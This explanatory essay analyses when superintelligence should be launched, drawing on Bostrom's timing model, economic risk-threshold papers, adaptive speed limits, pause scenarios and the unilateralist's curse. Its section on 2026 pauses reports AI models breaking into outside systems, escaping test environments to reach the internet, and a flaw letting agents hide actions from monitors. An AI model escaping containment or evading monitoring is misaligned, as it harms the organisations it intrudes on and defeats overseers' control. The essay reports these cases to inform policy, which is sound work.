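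If medicine proves harder and superintelligence adds only 20 years, people would have 60 years instead of 40, and the threshold would fall to 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33%. That is still far above the 3% risk of extinction from AI that the median expert gave in the forecasting tournament.

These averages also assume that everyone benefits. Suppose only one person in ten got the treatment and the rest lived as long as they do now. The average would be 176 years and the threshold 77%, but nine people in ten would face a large risk of death with no gain in lifespan.

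### How long to wait

The 97% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching, but developers could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom therefore adds a model in which the probability of catastrophe falls by a fixed fraction each year while people keep dying at the usual rate.

Suppose the probability of catastrophe starts at 50% and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, and each of them had a 50% chance of surviving an immediate launch, so the loss from waiting is equivalent to 1.25 points, and it is better to wait. Once the risk is down to 20%, another year lowers it by only 1 point, while the loss is equivalent to 2 points, so it is better to launch.

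In between, there is a level of risk at which the benefit of waiting equals the cost. Bostrom's formula gives it as:

(m − n) ÷ (m + r)

Here m is the current yearly death rate (1 ÷ 40, or 0.025), and n is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1 ÷ 1,400, or about 0.0007). r is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk, about 0.051 in this example. The result is 32%, a level the world would reach after nearly nine years.

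The table applies the formula to other cases. Each column shows how much of the remaining risk safety work removes in a year.

| Catastrophe probability now | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | No delay | 3.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
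| 80% | 14.3 years | 18.0 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast and very slow progress on safety both favour an early launch. If safety work removes 90% of the risk each year, even a very dangerous system becomes fairly safe within two years, and there is little reason to wait longer. If it removes only 1% a year, many people die during the wait while the system becomes hardly any safer. The longest delays come when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily. In the model, never launching is best only if the risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing.

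In the model, the best time to launch on the person-affecting view is often while the risk is still high. In the nine-year example, people live for 774 years on average, even with a 32% chance that everyone dies at launch. Waiting until the risk fell to 1% would take 76 years. By then about 85% of the people alive today would have died of other causes, too early to benefit from the launch, and the average would be 240 years.

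The best launch date also depends on age. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, the formula implies that launching immediately is best for a person with ten years left to live, while waiting about 15 years is best for a person with 60 years left. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, so a society that gives priority to the worst off should launch sooner.

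### Do distant years count as much?

Many people care less about benefits that are further in the future, which economists represent with a discount rate. At a rate of 3%, a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as a year of life now. The expected 1,400 years then shrink to the equivalent of about 33, and the expected 40 years shrink to 18. The threshold for launching now rather than never falls from 97% to 44%, and the best delay in the nine-year example rises to 15 years.

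Discounting can also favour an earlier launch. If life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, the best delay in the same example is 8.5 years without discounting and 5.7 years with it, because people who discount the future are less willing to wait for a better life.

Each extra year of life may also be worth less than the one before. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Using estimates from health economics, he values 1,400 years at about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times. This raises the 5.7-year delay to about nine years. But researchers made those estimates for ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether they hold for a life of many centuries.

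Someone who thinks 70 years is a full life, and that further years add little, would want to wait much longer. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people undervalue old age because it now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study suggests old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that they would risk everyone's life for another thousand years.

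### Bostrom's advice and his caveats

In a more detailed model, Bostrom supposes that safety work speeds up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study that system directly. Progress slows again after they solve the easier problems. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before putting it to wide use.

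This plan requires developers to study a dangerous system without letting it escape, and the containment failures of 2026 are a reason to doubt that they can. It also requires them to pause when a rival may be only a few months behind. Bostrom thinks a leading company could use some of its lead for extra precautions, but he accepts that fierce competition leaves little time for them.

He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Nobody controls the date of superintelligence, and a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. It could come so early that people see it as pointless and refuse to pause later. Research could move to secret military projects, or a temporary ban could become permanent. He also leaves out future generations and some stranger questions, such as whether AI systems have interests that matter morally.

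### What if AI makes people richer but not longer-lived?

Bostrom's high thresholds depend on AI extending people's lives. Economists more often treat AI as a source of growth, and each extra dollar is worth less to people as they get richer.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studies a society that chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom notes in his summary of the paper that the best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

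Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people value being alive at six times their consumption. A year's growth is then worth 0.1 times their consumption, and the expected loss from the risk is 0.01 × 6, or 0.06 times their consumption, so they should keep running the AI. As they get richer, they value being alive more highly relative to their consumption. They should stop when that value reaches ten times their consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

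How soon that happens depends on a number that economists call relative risk aversion. When it is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| Relative risk aversion | How long to run the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |

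The two societies face the same technology and danger, but one should accept more than seven times as much risk as the other.

Jones also found that a society should accept much more risk if AI lowers death rates, since people who are already rich may gain far more from a longer life than from more money. His results therefore conflict less with Bostrom's than they first seem to, and much of the difference comes from what each expects AI to provide.

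*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares two futures. In one, people keep making the important decisions and the economy grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over those decisions and growth is much faster, perhaps 20% to 30% a year, but everyone dies immediately if the AI has the wrong goals. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, a planner who wants the best for humanity would accept up to a 45% risk of extinction if relative risk aversion is 1, but only 0.28% if it is 1.5.

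The answer changes so much because, when relative risk aversion is above 1, wellbeing has a maximum that no amount of consumption can exceed. At 1.5, each fourfold increase in consumption halves the gap between people's wellbeing and that maximum. In this model people are already very close to the maximum, so even enormous wealth would add almost nothing compared with what extinction would take away.

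The gap between the two thresholds depends on how rich people are assumed to be already. The thresholds of 45% and 0.28% correspond to consumption about 47,000 times the level at which life would have no value. If people today consume only 100 times that level, the same equations give thresholds of 64% and 6%. These are still far apart, but a planner with the 6% threshold could accept the median expert's 3% risk, which exceeds the 0.28% threshold.

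Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which fit most estimates of how individuals behave. They acknowledge that those estimates may not show how much risk of extinction humanity should accept. People's choices about their own savings are weak evidence of whether they would risk human extinction.

The planner's discount rate also matters. At 3%, wellbeing a hundred years from now counts only about a twentieth as much as wellbeing today. With relative risk aversion of 1 and 30% growth, the planner would accept even the certainty of extinction, provided it came at least 42 years after AI took over. With relative risk aversion of 1.5, the gap would have to be at least 196 years. Growiec and Prettner note that without discounting, the planner would never trade an endless human future for one that ends.

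### Paying to make AI safer

Developers and governments can also pay to reduce the danger. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones argues that heavy spending could be worthwhile even for people who care only about themselves.

When regulating other risks, American agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million per death, removing a 1% risk of death from AI is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. Americans shouldn't necessarily spend that much, because the money might achieve nothing. But spending 1% of national income, or roughly $900 per person, would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about 0.01 percentage points.

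Growiec and Prettner likewise conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. People with very different risk thresholds can accept this conclusion, because someone willing to launch at a 45% risk would still much rather launch at 5%, as long as reducing the risk did not take too long.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

On an impersonal view, extinction destroys much more than the remaining years of people alive today. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 8 billion people alive at any time, those people would live a total of 8,000 trillion years. Giving everyone alive today an extra 1,360 years would add only about 11 trillion. If superintelligence did nothing for future people, the highest risk of extinction that would justify launching it now rather than never would fall from 97% to about 0.14%.

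The threshold rises again if future people would benefit too. If superintelligence made every future life twice as good, the threshold would be about 50%. But later generations could enjoy those benefits even if the launch were long delayed. Waiting 76 years would take up less than 0.01% of a million-year civilisation's future, and in the earlier example it would cut the probability of catastrophe from 50% to 1%.

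In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that even very long delays in developing technology can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction. For example, if a civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would use up 1% of its future. The delay would be worth accepting if it raised the chance of having that future at all by about one percentage point.

Waiting is still risky on this view, because a war or an engineered disease could destroy humanity in the meantime. Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 0.1% a year, a little higher than Toby Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* for dangers other than AI. We can find the best launch date for humanity as a whole by using this figure in Bostrom's formula instead of the yearly death rate. If the risk of catastrophe from AI starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, humanity should wait about 64 years, until the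 risk is about 2%. Under the person-affecting version, the best wait was nine years, with a 32% risk at launch.

### Consent, children and the few who decide

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks requiring everyone's agreement would be too much, since a single refusal would then block superintelligence forever, but that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The comparison with surgery leaves out this problem, because a heart patient risks only his own life. An old man who launched superintelligence to save himself would also risk the life of his granddaughter, who could have expected to live another 70 years.

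Bostrom accepts that people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but says others will want an earlier one to save their parents and grandparents, so the two effects may roughly cancel out. Häggström answers that this still leaves out anyone not yet alive.

A pause would also affect people who had not agreed to it. A woman might die during a ten-year halt from a cancer that AI could otherwise have cured. Readers who discussed the paper online disagreed about whether a halt would harm her or merely fail to help her. One compared a government that stops AI development to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. Another replied that a patient can sue a factory whose fumes gave her cancer, but not a scientist who retired the year before he would have found a cure. People usually need a stronger reason to expose others to danger than to withhold a possible benefit, which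 supports Häggström's position. But a government that forbids research does more than withhold help, so the woman would have some claim to an explanation.

Häggström also criticises Bostrom for counting wellbeing instead of asking what people want. He suspects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Bostrom notes that what people say they want may rest on false beliefs about AI or a wish to seem respectable. Some people would probably change their minds if they learned more, but overruling people's objections would still be an extreme form of paternalism, because they would die if their fears proved correct.

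Several readers argued that people alive today already care about the future, since they want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he does not consider the person-affecting view the whole truth, but that it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that philosophers can usefully work out what each part implies. He added that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity goes extinct.

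The critic's distinction makes a large difference in the model. Another reader tested the model by assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. In the nine-year example, they could then wait about 22 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 32% to 16%. Bostrom's early dates therefore depend on giving future people almost no weight.

Another objection starts from a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simplest model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan monstrous, but anyone who cares about the future should prefer it to the first because it guarantees survivors who can have children.

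Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that he never meant it to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may be worse than letting a dangerous technology go ahead, and that many people object to such unequal outcomes. This is a fair defence of his paper, but in making it he concedes that a rise in average life expectancy is not enough to justify the risk.

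Other readers complained that he gives no probability that ordinary medicine will greatly extend life without superintelligence. He does consider that possibility, and he agrees that progress against ageing would favour a later launch. If remaining life expectancy without superintelligence rose from 40 years to 200, the best delay in the nine-year example would grow to about 37 years. People who want to live much longer therefore have a reason to fund research on ageing as well as AI.

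One online reader expected people to cite the surgery comparison and "swift to harbor" to argue for speed, despite Bostrom's caveats. Häggström dreads the paper reaching policymakers and worries that it will encourage Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, to press ahead. Any politician or company head who launched superintelligence would be choosing for everyone else. Growiec and Prettner think such leaders seem unusually willing to take existential risks and may also feel that competition forces them to. If so, they could choose like the planner who accepts a 45% risk, even if most of humanity would set the limit at 0.28%.

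### Which mistake costs more?

Someone who counts only people alive today and expects superintelligence to give them centuries of healthy life would consider a permanent ban that proves unnecessary a worse mistake than development that ends in catastrophe. The average person would lose 1,360 years of life to the ban and 40 to the catastrophe. She may still want to wait several years if the risk is high and falling.

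If AI mainly brings wealth, and people value extra wealth much less as they get richer, a missed warning does far more harm than a false alarm. If the highest acceptable risk is 0.28%, even the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% is too high. That estimate includes the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence by 2100, so the risk if somebody does would be higher.

On an impersonal view, extinction is far worse than a delay of a few decades. But if superintelligence would make the future vastly better, a permanent ban could be almost as bad as extinction. Someone who holds this view should therefore support a long delay but worry about whether it will end.

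Two people can agree that extinction would be terrible, yet one might tolerate at most a 1% risk of it and the other up to 90%, depending on whose lives they count and how much they expect AI to improve them. If both accept the median expert's estimate of 3%, the first will want to stop developing advanced AI and the second will want to continue.

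## Which mistake is easier to correct, developing AI too fast or too slowly?

A country that finds it has been developing AI too slowly can speed up, but one that has been going too fast may slow down too late to undo the damage. Option value is the gain from delaying an irreversible step until you know more. For example, a couple moving to a new town might rent for a year before they buy a house. If they like the town, they have wasted a year's rent, but if they hate it, they can leave without having to sell a house.

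In Bostrom's timing model, the risk from superintelligence and the speed at which safety work lowers it are both known. But option value matters when people don't know how dangerous a technology is and might find out by waiting.

### When it pays to wait

Suppose a technology brings a gain of 10 in each of two periods if it is safe and a loss of 25 in each if it is dangerous. There is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, and once people start using it they cannot stop. The average result of going ahead immediately is:

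0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 6

That is better than never using the technology, which is worth 0. But suppose researchers can spend the first period finding out whether it is dangerous. People who wait for the answer lose the first period's gain, then go ahead only if the technology is safe:

0.8 × 10 = 8

Waiting forgoes an average gain of 8 in the first period but avoids an average loss of 10, so waiting is better by 2, its option value.

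If the risk were 5%, going ahead immediately would be worth 16.5 and waiting 9.5, because the delay would lose far more value than the knowledge would add. The two choices are equally good at a risk of about 17%. Without the research, people should go ahead at any risk below about 29%. Between 17% and 29%, going ahead is better than giving up, but waiting is better than both.

Researchers may also fail to notice a danger. If they had only a 50% chance of detecting it, waiting would be worth 8 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 25 = 5.5, slightly less than going ahead immediately. In this example, their chance of detecting the danger must be above 60% to justify the delay.

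Waiting also loses its advantage when people can use the technology for one period and then abandon it if it has done harm. Going ahead would then be worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 25 = 11, compared with 8 for waiting.

### Learning by study and learning by use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries that have switched will be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

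In this model, the best policy is to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, then in others as time passes without one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology will lead to a disaster, and that if a disaster is coming, it has a 10% chance of arriving each year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8%, and after twenty years to about 3%.

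Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if a disaster would do a lot of damage, people should adopt the technology more slowly when it improves faster. One reason is that a more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong. Another is that a short delay loses a smaller share of the benefits. Suppose people discount future benefits by 5% a year. If the benefits grow by 1% a year, their total value is about 25 times the first year's benefit, so missing that year loses 4% of the total. If they grow by 4% a year, the total is about 100 times that benefit, so missing the first year loses only 1%.

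This result depends on the technology improving as fast with few users as with many. AI companies that could not sell their products would have less money for research, so delaying use might also slow improvement.

The model also assumes that dangers come to light with time, however many people use the technology. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows how much depends on this assumption. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where harms appear only in real use. A social media company might test a new algorithm for a few weeks and find nothing wrong, but miss how it affects people's behaviour once everyone they know is using it.

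In his model of learning by doing, people are more likely to discover a danger when they have adopted the technology in a larger share of its possible uses. The table applies this model to the example above and to the same example with a 30% risk, at which going ahead permanently would do more harm than good on average. It assumes that study always reveals the danger.

| How people discover the danger | Can they stop later? | Best start if the risk is 20% | Best start if the risk is 30% |
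|---|---|---|---|
| By study | No | Wait | Wait |
| By study | Yes | Adopt it everywhere | Wait |
| By use | No | Adopt it in 80% of uses | Adopt it in 47% of uses |
| By use | Yes | Adopt it everywhere | Adopt it everywhere |

When people can discover a technology's danger only by using it, and cannot stop using it afterwards, a chance to learn makes an optimistic government more careful and a pessimistic one bolder. Without that chance, the optimistic government, which puts the risk at 20%, would adopt the technology everywhere, and the pessimistic one, which puts it at 30%, would not adopt it at all. A partial trial lets both learn about the danger while limiting the damage if it is real.

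This is a good argument against waiting for proof of safety when the feared harms are lost jobs, misinformation or cyberattacks, which are the ones Gans mainly has in mind. It doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would survive to use what the trial revealed. Both papers are also about when people should adopt AI, but a slow release gives no protection against a system that escapes while its developer is still testing it, as several did in 2026.

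Regulators could also try to learn from small-scale use. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator choose between releasing a system immediately and trying it first in a "sandbox", a restricted test setting. After a trial, the regulator would either release the system to the public or withdraw it. Their plan works only if the sandbox can contain the system. They argue that taxing harmful systems would work less well, because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator cannot see what each believes.

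### A speed limit that regulators can change

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that people can scale up but never scale back down. They learn about it both as they scale it up and as time passes. Regulators may not know which kind of learning will reveal a danger, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for a policy that works in either case.

The resulting policy is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator sets a maximum level for the technology based on everything she has learned so far, and companies may always stay below it. For example, she might let companies double the computing power behind their largest models each year, but keep the limit where it is if tests show that the models deceive their developers.

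Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better result in the worst case, considering everything the company might learn and how much it might favour speed. The regulator sets the limit at the level she would choose if she ran the company herself with only her own information. The model assumes that companies know at least as much as she does and are keener to scale up than society is. A company that stays below the limit therefore probably knows of a danger or wants to wait for more information, and society would also want it to hold back for either reason.

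That assumption fits an AI developer that would keep much of the profit from success while other people bore much of the harm from failure. It fits a hospital less well, because a hospital that fears lawsuits may refuse to use a good diagnostic system. Rules that limit how fast AI is adopted would not correct that mistake.

If the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is also the only policy that both has this guarantee and gives a regulator no reason to abandon it later. But the theorem doesn't determine how high the limit should be. That depends on how dangerous the regulator thinks the technology is, so an optimist and a pessimist could both adopt speed limits but choose very different ones.

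### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

A regulator who slows one company down also has to think about its rivals. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether the regulator can promise both that AI development will stay below a certain level of danger and that it will not fall too far behind. The answer depends on how quickly safety research makes AI safer, which nobody knows.

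Gan's main scenario begins when AI can do all the work of software engineers and ends when it is better than top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator makes two promises:

- The risk of catastrophe will never exceed a ceiling of just under 5% a month for three leading companies together.
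- No stage of development will come more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

Without any safety research, the last and most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times to reach that ceiling. If a company devoted all its computing power to this research, each halving would take about 2.9 months, and all of them together at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay.

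But if safety research were half as productive as the scenario assumes, the job would take more than 34 months and no plan could keep both promises. Keeping both might be possible only if productivity were at least 57% of the assumed level (17.2 ÷ 30).

The company also has to develop the new models. In the plan Gan studies most closely, it uses all its computing power for safety research for the first year, then follows the original 18-month development schedule a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so by then the company has four times as much as it started with. Development that would have taken half of its computing power without the delay now takes an eighth, and the rest can go to safety research.

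| Lowest productivity of safety research that the regulator must allow for | Can she promise both? | Value of services customers lose over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 of the assumed level | No | |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% |
| The assumed level | Yes | 4.1% |

If safety research is 69% as productive as assumed, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, so they lose all the value of the first two years and 13% of the value of the first five. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, the company could serve customers again after 7.5 months, and customers would lose only 4.1% of the value over five years. The risk of catastrophe would still be about 8%.

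Gan acknowledges that these inputs are judgments rather than measurements. The 75% risk, the 18 months and the 12-month deadline come from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*. The assumed productivity of safety research is based on the project's view that outside assessors with the power to enforce a cap could lower the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan converts this into an assumption that safety research at a company's usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later danger each month.

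Other forecasts are much lower. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%. If the risk at full speed were 5%, and the ceiling were lowered in proportion, the same plan would reduce the risk to roughly 0.3%. Customers would still lose 13% of their services, but the risk would fall by about 5 percentage points instead of 67.

A monthly ceiling also protects less than it seems to. A company could run a risk of nearly 5% every month for 30 months without breaking the rule, and the total risk would be about 77%. The plan's total risk is much lower because its monthly risk stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

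### Slowing down at the wrong time

Slowing down can make AI more dangerous. In Gan's model, danger comes both from each new step in capability and from having a dangerous model around. A slower company still takes every step, and it spends longer with each model. If it cut its research on new models so that development took 30 months instead of 18, and safety research achieved nothing, the probability of catastrophe would rise by 5.4 percentage points.

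A pause can also come too late. At full speed, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. We assume that the company continues safety research at its usual level during a pause and then resumes development at the same pace. A short pause then lowers the risk if it comes at the start, but raises it if it comes after about month 16. By that point the current model is very dangerous, and little development remains for new safety research to make safer. A regulator who waits until the danger is obvious may therefore act too late for a pause to help.

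Pausing at the very start also has drawbacks, because safety researchers may learn more from advanced models and their early findings may not apply to later ones. In one of Gan's examples, research is three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge loses its value. The best time to begin a year's pause is then just after month nine, which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for starting immediately. This gives some support to Bostrom's advice to build quickly and then pause, but the advantage is small and disappears if the company pauses too late.

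### What a delay cannot give back

Some of the harm from delay is also permanent. A government that lifts a needless pause cannot bring back the people AI might have saved. Their deaths are as final as deaths in an AI catastrophe, but the survivors of a needless pause can still change the policy, while extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

A country that pauses AI development may also lose a lead it cannot regain. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If a less careful rival moved ahead during a long pause, the country that paused could resume its work but could no longer set the pace of AI development.

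Ending a pause can also be dangerous. If companies keep buying computer chips while an agreement stops them from training larger models, they may progress very rapidly once it ends. Safety researchers would then have less time to study each new model than if there had been no pause. An agreement could reduce this problem by limiting chips as well as training, or by raising the limit on training in stages.

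Rules can also last longer than the reasons for them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) discusses "ossification", in which the procedures for changing a rule become so burdensome that agencies cannot or will not update it. A limit on computing power that is sensible today might be pointless in five years, when researchers could build the same system with much less of it. Legislators could give such a rule an expiry date, which would force them to decide whether it was still needed. But companies would then have a reason to lobby against renewing it, even if the danger remained.

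Moving fast can also lock people into one technology. Gans describes research on nuclear power, where early choices made for military reasons led the industry to build certain reactors instead of designs that might have been safer and more efficient. The same could happen with AI if companies put nearly all their effort into one kind of system. By the time its harms were clear, the alternatives might be too far behind to replace it. Gans therefore recommends public funding for other approaches, which would make it easier to switch later and wouldn't slow anyone down.

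A short delay is therefore usually easier to correct than a catastrophe. Some people may die whom AI would have saved, but everyone else can still reconsider. The case for delay weakens as the delay gets longer, because more people die, rivals catch up and the rules become harder to remove. A ban that nobody could ever lift would have no option value, because it would rule out developing AI later.

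### Preparing without slowing down

A related argument is that governments should prepare for powerful AI to arrive soon, because preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) set out the case for and against this in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

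If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies could release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives only in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for technical experts and ways of testing AI, but those would be useful anyway.

Sarma and colleagues also give reasons not to push this argument too far. Money spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on present ones. Rules made too early may burden small companies more than large ones, restrict open-source software and hinder people who use AI to defend against attacks. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that were never pursued. Taken to an extreme, the argument could also justify almost any spending, since any extra precaution might be the one that prevents a catastrophe.

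They recommend starting with measures that would be worthwhile whenever AGI arrives, and timing the rest according to the evidence. Governments should base security measures on what AI systems can do in tests before release, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Governments can usually wait for signs of lost jobs or falling wages before expanding support for workers, but they need to set up the programmes in advance.

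This is good advice for preparation, where mistakes are fairly easy to correct. A government can give its AI testers other work if progress stalls. The advice is less useful for deciding on a long halt to development, whose value depends on the level of risk. Sarma and colleagues also doubt that governments will respond automatically when AI passes an agreed threshold. They point out that AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that researchers designed to last for years, and that no single result changed policy dramatically. A plan to go fast now and stop when the danger becomes clear would need governments to respond in a way they have not so far.

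### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily held back some of their work in 2026. These pauses were short, but they show what companies can learn by stopping for a while.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gave two reasons for the company's first pause. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its own safety rules. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring.

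OpenAI's pause in training was only partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations were continuing while the largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI later said it had started that run on 28 August.

Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

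OpenAI's August measures did not prevent another escape. In September, one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use of these models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The company blocked the models' internet access during the pause, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

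During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting software flaws and configuration errors the company had not known about. OpenAI said it had fixed these weaknesses and had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. One flaw, in the widely used data-compression program Brotli, could have let attackers run their own code on other companies' systems.

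The pause therefore had option value, because OpenAI learned about dangers it had missed and changed its systems before it continued. Outsiders still know little about how well the changes work. On 22 October, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reported that they had found several other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not checked the fixes.

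The cost is also unclear. OpenAI wrote in August that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure in money and did not separate the cost of the pause from the cost of the work. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, and this extra use continues after the pause ends.

OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, too short for a rival that needs a year to catch up. The pauses were long enough to repair faulty software, but making the models themselves safer could take much longer. At the rate Gan assumes, a company that put all its computing power into safety research for 11 days would reduce the danger from its later models by only about 8%.

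## What happens when the most optimistic developer decides for everyone?

If any one of several developers can release a dangerous system, the developer least worried about it decides, in practice, whether it gets released. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their own work in 2026, but neither could make other developers hold back theirs.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian farmer who had a dozen or two rabbits imported in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have imported wild rabbits but had not. Austin's rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

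The unilateralist's curse can occur even if everyone involved is unselfish and unbiased. Suppose five such developers examine an unsafe system, and each independently has a 10% chance of judging it safe and releasing it. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. With ten equally careful developers, it rises to 65% because there are more chances for someone to be wrong. In general, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is each developer's chance of making the mistake and N is the number of developers.

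Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. The highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated what the item was worth.

### Votes, vetoes and shared mistakes

The curse also works in reverse. If every developer has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides, and a single false alarm can block a safe system. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

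The table compares three rules for five developers. In the first two columns of percentages, each developer has a 10% chance of misjudging any system, independently of the others. In the last column, each developer still misjudges 10% of unsafe systems, but half of those mistakes come from a flaw that misleads all five.

| Who decides | Unsafe system released | Safe system blocked | Unsafe system released, with a shared blind spot |
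|---|---|---|---|
| Any one developer can release it | 41% | 0.001% | 28% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% | 5.0% |

Sharing evidence weakens the curse because developers who see the same test results disagree less often. If all the developers relied completely on one test, the chance of a wrong release would be 10%, however many of them there were. But a vote would then be useless, since everyone would miss any flaw that the test missed. Even with the partial blind spot in the table, a majority vote lets through more than five times as many unsafe systems as it would if the developers' mistakes were independent.

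AI developers may well have such blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that different AI models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Companies that use AI to check AI could therefore all miss the same danger. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises a similar concern that safety techniques that look like several layers of protection may all fail for the same reason.

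### When everyone else says no

A developer can also protect against the curse by treating other people's judgements as evidence. Suppose half of all systems are safe and each developer has a 10% chance of misjudging any system. A developer who judges a system safe should be 90% confident on her own evidence alone. If she then learns that four others independently judged it unsafe, the chance that it is safe falls to about 1 in 730.

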